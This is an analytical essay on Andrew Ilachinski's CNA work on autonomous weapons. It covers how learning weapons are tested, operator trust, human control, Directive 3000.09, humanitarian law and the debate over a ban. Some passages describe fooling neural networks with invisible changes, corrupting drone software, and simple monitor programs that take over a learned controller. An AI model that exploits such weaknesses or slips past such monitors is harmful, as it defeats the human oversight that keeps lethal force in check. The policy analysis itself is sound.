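The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the missions, and an enemy has every reason to make them differ. In one of Ilachinski's examples, a change invisible to people makes a neural network mistake a panda in a photograph for a gibbon. Random photographs would almost never contain that change, so a system could pass thousands of trials and still be vulnerable to it. An opponent who discovers the change can use it every time, making a failure that was one in a billion in testing routine in battle. Copies of the same software may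 also fail together, so 60 failures could all happen on the same afternoon.

A weapon that keeps learning also violates the assumption that the version in service is the one that passed its tests. If it updates itself after every mission, each version has a record of only one mission. Testers can freeze the software and test it again, but then the weapon can no longer adapt in the field, which was the reason for letting it learn.

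### The directive and the practice

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required testing to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Weapons had to work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Trained operators had to be able to understand the controls, follow the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.

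Ilachinski compares these rules with a process that engineers draw as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side from assembled parts to checks on the finished system. The process depends on knowing at the start everything that will need testing at the end. Engineers can do this for a requirement like "reach 300 knots" but not for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Cost is another obstacle. In the full CNA report, Ilachinski cites an estimate that testing critical software in conventional systems costs seven times as much as developing it, and he expects the ratio to be at least as high for autonomous systems.

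Ilachinski goes too far when he says that existing practice made no allowance for such demands. US law already defined operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Testers can also look for unforeseen problems by varying conditions at random or having a team try to defeat the weapon. But no test can show that they have found them all, so testers cannot fully meet the directive as worded.

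The 2015 working group wanted to spread testing throughout development and keep the evidence for later versions. It also proposed monitoring weapons in use. In a drone, for example, learned software could do the steering while a much simpler program checks the position and takes over before the drone leaves its approved area. Testers then mainly need to verify the simple program. This is probably the group's best idea, but it works only for limits that a simple program can check, such as position and speed, and not for telling a soldier from a farmer.

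Ilachinski's sixth recommendation, that testers borrow from complexity researchers, could also help. Running a simulation from many starting points may expose a failure before the weapon flies, but only under conditions that the simulation includes.

### Trust and retesting

In the research Ilachinski draws on, trust is a person's expectation that a machine will help in an uncertain situation where the person could come to harm. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little ignore it even where it works. Suppose a drone identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. An operator who expects it to be right 80% of the time in all weather will overrule it too often on clear days and too rarely in fog.

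Misplaced trust in automated weapons has killed people. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board review found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. People were supervising the system, but human supervision prevents few errors if the supervisors have no reason to doubt the machine.

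Ilachinski argues that trust can't be certified because it has no absolute measure and grows as people work with a machine. That is true of the feeling of trust, but testers can measure how operators behave. They can plant errors in an exercise, then count how often operators catch them and how often operators overrule the machine when it is right. This makes trust the easiest of his four obstacles to deal with, if testers stop using scripts that operators can predict.

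Ilachinski says that a learning weapon needs periodic recertification, at intervals that depend on its history, but he doesn't say how to set those intervals. The 2012 directive already required new tests after changes to a weapon, including checks for new operating states and for changes in how the weapon moves between them. Those checks suit software with distinct modes, such as "search" and "track". But a neural network can change how it classifies thousands of images without gaining or losing a mode, so the rule gave testers little help with learning systems.

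### Performance against understanding

Ilachinski also claims that people must make a fundamental trade-off between an AI that reaches a given level of performance and one they can understand. His main evidence is AlphaGo, but one strong program that people can't understand doesn't prove that an understandable one could never play as well.

A footnote in the full CNA report mentions a possible counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A 2016 method from MIT trains a neural network to select a few phrases from a text and classify the text from those alone. A reader can then see which words mattered, though not how the network weighed them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for data with meaningful categories, such as criminal records, simple models often do as well as opaque ones. The trade-off is more plausible for raw images and radar signals,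 which weapons mostly rely on. It is better to treat it as common in current methods than as inevitable.

### Harder to jam, harder to recall

Ilachinski's ninth recommendation addresses how autonomy can both reduce and increase cyber risk. A remotely piloted drone may have to abandon its mission if an enemy jams the link to its pilot, whereas an autonomous one can carry on. But an enemy who gets into the autonomous drone's software may be able to alter its decisions, and malware may be harder to detect in a machine whose normal behaviour is hard to predict.

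Ilachinski mentions two incidents from 2011. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and credited its cyber warfare unit with the capture, and a virus that records keystrokes infected drone control computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Neither shows an attack on a machine's judgement, and he offers them only as hints of what such attacks might look like in the future.

Jamming usually affects the drones within range, while a corrupted software update could affect every drone that installs it. Making drones independent of the radio link has another drawback, which Ilachinski does not discuss here. If a drone continues its mission after losing the signal, its commander can't call it off. Designers can program it to return home when it loses contact, but then an enemy can end its mission by jamming it.

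### Testing in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has now written much of the guidance that was missing in 2017. In December 2024 it issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook on testing such systems during development followed in February 2025. Under its approach, testing continues after a system enters service, much as the 2015 working group had proposed.

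Researchers have also begun working on problems that ordinary trials miss. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023, DARPA and the Air Force tested a modified F-16 flown by machine-learning software, with safety pilots on board. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. This shows that a well-funded team can retest a learning system quickly, at least with one aircraft and a pilot ready to take over.

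The offices that test weapons have become weaker. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing office, from about 94 people to 46, saying that much of its work was redundant. His AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid deployment, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The law requires operational testing for major weapons programmes, but a programme that buys cheap drones can fall below the spending threshold for that category.

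## Human control of lethal force, in the report and in other CNA work

When tests leave doubts about a weapon, the usual remedy is to keep a person involved in each attack. The protection this gives depends on what the person actually does.

### Operator, judge and fail-safe

Ilachinski takes his account of the human role from Paul Scharre, the author of *The Coming Swarm*. From 2008 to 2013 Scharre took a leading part in writing the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems, according to a note in Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Scharre distinguishes three roles:

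- The essential operator does something the weapon can't do without, such as holding a laser on the target until the missile arrives.
- The moral judge decides whether an attack is right, for example when a family is sheltering beside the tank.
- The fail-safe watches for malfunctions or changed circumstances, and stops the attack.

A missile that steers itself no longer needs a person to keep a laser on the target, but a person can still decide whether to launch it and, if the communications link holds, call it off. Judging an attack requires knowledge of the surroundings, while stopping a faulty one requires time and some evidence that the machine is wrong. A commander can therefore be fully responsible for an attack but unable to stop it when the weapon fails. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021) likewise separates the legal and moral questions about "meaningful" control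 from the question of what makes control effective for safety.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner, but the captain authorised the launch, so a person was in the loop. In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer blames the crew's unwillingness to question the computer, which had marked the aircraft as a presumed enemy fighter. But the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had only minutes to decide. They seem to have trusted the label and overlooked measurements from the same system that contradicted it.

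The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 is a clearer example of deference. *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), by the analyst Larry Lewis, reconstructs the events. An early-warning aircraft had reported the jet as friendly, but the Patriot misclassified it as a ballistic missile. The operator made the decisive choice but provided almost no safeguard, ordering the launchers into operating mode without examining the track. The system fired a few seconds later.

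### What the Harpy does to the categories

Ilachinski describes the Harpy inconsistently. He lists it as both supervised and out of the loop. He also presents it as one of the few weapons that choose their own targets, then writes on the next page that no autonomous weapons exist. In the October 2017 follow-up, he calls it the only possible exception.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "target". The people who launch a Harpy choose to attack enemy radars in a particular area, and the machine then chooses which radar to attack. Either choice can be called selecting the target.

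The labels also leave out how much can change after launch. A weapon that searches an empty desert for ten minutes has less discretion than one that searches a city for six hours, yet both are labelled "out of the loop". A useful rule would therefore limit the search area, the duration and the type of target, regardless of the weapon's label.

### Putting the law into software

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to have a military need, to distinguish military targets from civilians, to keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and to avoid unnecessary suffering. Lawyers reviewing a new weapon have to consider how soldiers will use it, because the same weapon may be lawful at sea and unlawful in a town.

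Ilachinski himself argues that each of these principles requires a judgement that is hard to write into software. Military sensors can recognise a tank, which is a lawful target in almost any battle. A school is normally protected, but it can become a military objective if fighters start shooting from it, and can stop being one when they leave. In 2017 he thought AI could not do this kind of reasoning.

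Better AI removes only part of this difficulty. Software may now interpret a scene far better than it could then, but a camera can't always show who is inside a building, and it can't show what destroying the building would contribute to the campaign. A weapon would need intelligence from other sources and a way to detect when that intelligence was out of date.

Autonomy in weapons is not illegal in itself. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual*, which Ilachinski quotes, finds no rule that specifically restricts it and points out that homing munitions can reduce harm to civilians.

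### Can a robot be more ethical than a soldier?

A designer can give a machine moral rules, or reward good behaviour in training and hope that it learns to act morally. Ilachinski thinks programmers naturally prefer rules, but he doubts that rules are enough, because he concludes that even perfectly coded ones can produce harmful results. His example is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. Someone could get around it by dividing a harmful task among several robots, so that none of them knew its own part would hurt anyone.

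Asimov's laws are easy to criticize, since he wrote stories about how they go wrong. Soldiers' rules of engagement are often narrower. A program can enforce a rule like "do not fire within 500 metres of this hospital", but broad duties are harder to enforce.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the most developed case for armed robots in the report, which Ilachinski describes without endorsing. Arkin argues that robots feel no anger or fear, and that they can take risks to spare civilians because they don't need to protect themselves. He cites a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers reported mistreating noncombatants, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. He thinks that if robots could do better, there would be a moral duty to develop them.

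Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" is a program that checks each attack before the weapon fires. It first blocks any attack that would break the law or the rules of engagement, and allows the rest only if the weapon's orders require them. It then weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target. He concedes that it is too early to say whether this would work.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but it isn't evidence of how robots would perform. The governor also has to identify combatants before it can apply its first check, and a lack of anger won't stop a robot from killing a farmer it has misidentified as a fighter.

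### Whether to ban them

In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Ilachinski discusses the letter at length, mainly because of its signatories, who include Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking. They predict that if one power builds these weapons, others will follow, and that the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials and any major power could mass-produce them. They also report a concern that a country may go to war more readily when it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

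Ilachinski also cites concerns from a December 2016 document by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. It warns of "flash wars", as Scharre does, and adds that autonomous weapons are well suited to covert attacks that nobody can trace.

CNA's analysts have mostly argued the other way. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* says autonomous weapons may be the only feasible choice in two situations. One is when too many fast-moving weapons are attacking for people to direct the defence, and the other is when an area is too dangerous for crews and the enemy is jamming communications. It also predicts that some states will stay out of any treaty and that terrorist groups will obtain the technology regardless. It recommends starting with ships' defences and underwater missions, where few civilians are present.

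A treaty can restrain its members and make a weapon harder to buy even if some countries refuse to join, so possible holdouts are a weak objection on their own. Verification is a bigger problem, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one, and an inspector might see no difference from the outside.

Ilachinski takes no side on a ban, but he writes that autonomous robots will fill future battlefields and that only the timing and form are uncertain. His tenth recommendation is to study the accountability arguments and the limits that a ban would place on American missions.

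The answer would depend heavily on the treaty's wording. If 12 missiles reach a ship within a minute and an operator needs 30 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only two. A treaty that required approval for each shot would make this defence nearly useless, while one that exempted defence against missiles would not affect it. Ilachinski doesn't mention what American forces would gain if their opponents gave up such weapons. The study should count this too, because otherwise it could find only disadvantages.

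### What the Pentagon's directive forbids

Ilachinski contradicts himself about Directive 3000.09. In his January report, he writes that the directive "prohibits" lethal fully autonomous robots, but two pages later he writes that their development is "not strictly forbidden" if senior officials authorise it. In his October paper, he returns to the stronger claim, writing that the directive "expressly" prohibits their use.

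The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons did not ban them. A weapon needed no special approval if a person selected its targets, or if it was supervised, defended a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, and did not target people. Autonomous weapons that used only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment were also exempt. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other autonomous weapon before development and again before it entered service. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

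Still, the approval process may have discouraged them. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a CNA memorandum, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) found that nine years after the directive created this review, nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed it.

The January 2023 revision kept both rounds of approval and extended the exemption for supervised defence to cover uncrewed vehicles. Like the 2012 version, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it by hand.

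The review is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a new law. However, Congress has required notice of changes and regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The deputy secretary can already waive most of the review in urgent cases, and the waiver board in Hegseth's AI strategy might be able to as well.

Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The group works by consensus, so one country can hold up an agreement. In August 2018 Lewis complained that states and other groups were "still talking past one another", according to CNA's *Larry Lewis*.

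The group later received a mandate to work out elements of an international instrument in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Many governments favour banning weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against its successor in 2025, which passed with more than 150 votes. American consent to a strict treaty is therefore unlikely, as is the kind of ban whose effects Ilachinski wanted to study.

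### Lewis's evidence from mistaken attacks

Lewis spent years studying operations that had gone wrong before he took up the subject. He was lead analyst and co-author of the military's Joint Civilian Casualty Study, according to Just Security's *Larry Lewis*, and later directed CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI.

Lewis's 84-page CNA study, *Insights for the Third Offset*, appeared in September 2017. Its title refers to a Pentagon strategy for using AI and autonomy to regain a military edge. Lewis agrees with Ilachinski that industry leads the technology, that the Pentagon buys too slowly and that testing needs a new approach. He adds that military systems often fail to exchange information, a problem Ilachinski treats lightly. Lewis warns that these failures already raise the risk of killing civilians and friendly troops, and that autonomous systems could make the failures worse. The Patriot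 case fits this pattern, since the battery did not connect the early-warning aircraft's report with its own track.

Lewis also wants the Pentagon to write criteria for the senior officials who review weapons under Directive 3000.09. This proposal is more practical than Ilachinski's complaint that the directive's testing rules are impossible to meet, because the officials will have to make decisions about weapons even if the rules can't be met.

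The 2018 follow-up gives figures on human error. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they mistook for legitimate targets. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four people digging on a ridge, one apparently with a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one girl and wounded four. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties.

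This corrects an assumption in Ilachinski's discussion of testing, where the operator is the "ultimate arbiter" and fail-safe of unmanned weapons. It does not show that machines would make fewer mistakes. To show that, analysts would need to compare error rates for people and machines in similar conditions, as Lewis himself recommends.

One of his own cases also supports relying on human judgement. In Uruzgan in 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a convoy for about three and a half hours and mistook it for an enemy force. Image analysts had reported children, but the report never reached the troops on the ground. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots then saw people in brightly coloured clothes, recognised that they might be women, and stopped. An autonomous weapon might have continued the attack unless its designers had anticipated that clothing could help identify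 civilians.

Lewis's remedy is to move human judgement earlier. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned its operations to reduce the risk to civilians, and studied normal daily life before judging anything suspicious. Troops then had fewer decisions to make under fire. The civilian casualties they caused fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. Other things changed in the war over those years, so the new methods may not account for the whole decline, but they are a plausible cause. They also suit autonomous weapons well, because people can study an area for weeks before a launch even if they have no time to intervene afterwards.

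Lewis also uses Arkin's comparison with driverless cars against him. CNA cites a study in which such cars were five times as likely as ordinary ones to be in a crash, yet never at fault. They obeyed the law but did not anticipate bad drivers. Newer driverless cars have a much better safety record, so the figure is out of date. But Lewis is still right that a weapon can follow every legal rule it was given and kill people by mistake.

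Lewis opposes a complete ban. In April 2018 he argued that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes, CNA (2018) reports.

### From ethical concerns to 565 questions

In their December 2021 memorandum, Michael Stumborg, Becky Roh and Mark Rosen tried to make ethical principles usable by the people who buy and command weapons. They collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including papers by campaigners for a ban, military targeting doctrine and studies of facial recognition. They removed duplicates and any concern that autonomy did not cause, that was not legal or ethical, or that nobody could measure or act on. This left 565 questions in 13 groups, which they sent to Defense Department specialists for comment.

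A buyer can turn a question, such as whether a weapon can recognise surrender, into a contract requirement that testers can check. A commander can ask the same question before a mission. One of the 13 groups concerns how long a mission lasts and how much ground it covers, which the Harpy's labels don't describe.

This goes further than Ilachinski's call for a conceptual framework, because a buyer can use the questions before anyone agrees on a definition of autonomy. But the questions don't set the standard a weapon has to meet, so officials might disagree about whether one that recognises surrender in seven cases out of ten is good enough. Stumborg and colleagues also declined to rank the questions, because their importance varies with the mission. That is reasonable, but the full list would take over nine hours at a minute per question, so a commander has to choose among them and may have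 little time to do it.

Some people object that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. No test could settle that objection, so a list restricted to measurable concerns has little room for it. The memorandum can therefore help the Pentagon use autonomous weapons more carefully, but not decide whether to have them.

### Ilachinski's later views

In the October 2017 paper, Ilachinski looks beyond weapons, as he did that month when he spoke to Breaking Defense about AI's effect on human culture. He expects methods like AlphaGo's to match or beat people at a vast range of problems easier than Go. He notes that terrorists can already fit shop-bought drones with free image-recognition software. But he warns that the technologies a fully autonomous weapon needs might not all advance at the same rate.

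*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents to examine how AI could protect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the law forbids armies to attack civilians and also requires feasible precautions to protect them, and that the debate over AI has neglected the second duty. They propose, among other things, programs that warn when someone walks into the target area, when a vehicle being tracked may have been swapped for another, or when a building is marked with a red cross.

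These programs would give a person acting as a fail-safe the kind of independent evidence that the Patriot operator never looked at. They would have to be accurate, because crews soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Lewis and Ilachinski think many of the techniques are already available. The bigger obstacle may be a lack of demand, because they saw no military seeking new equipment to protect civilians.
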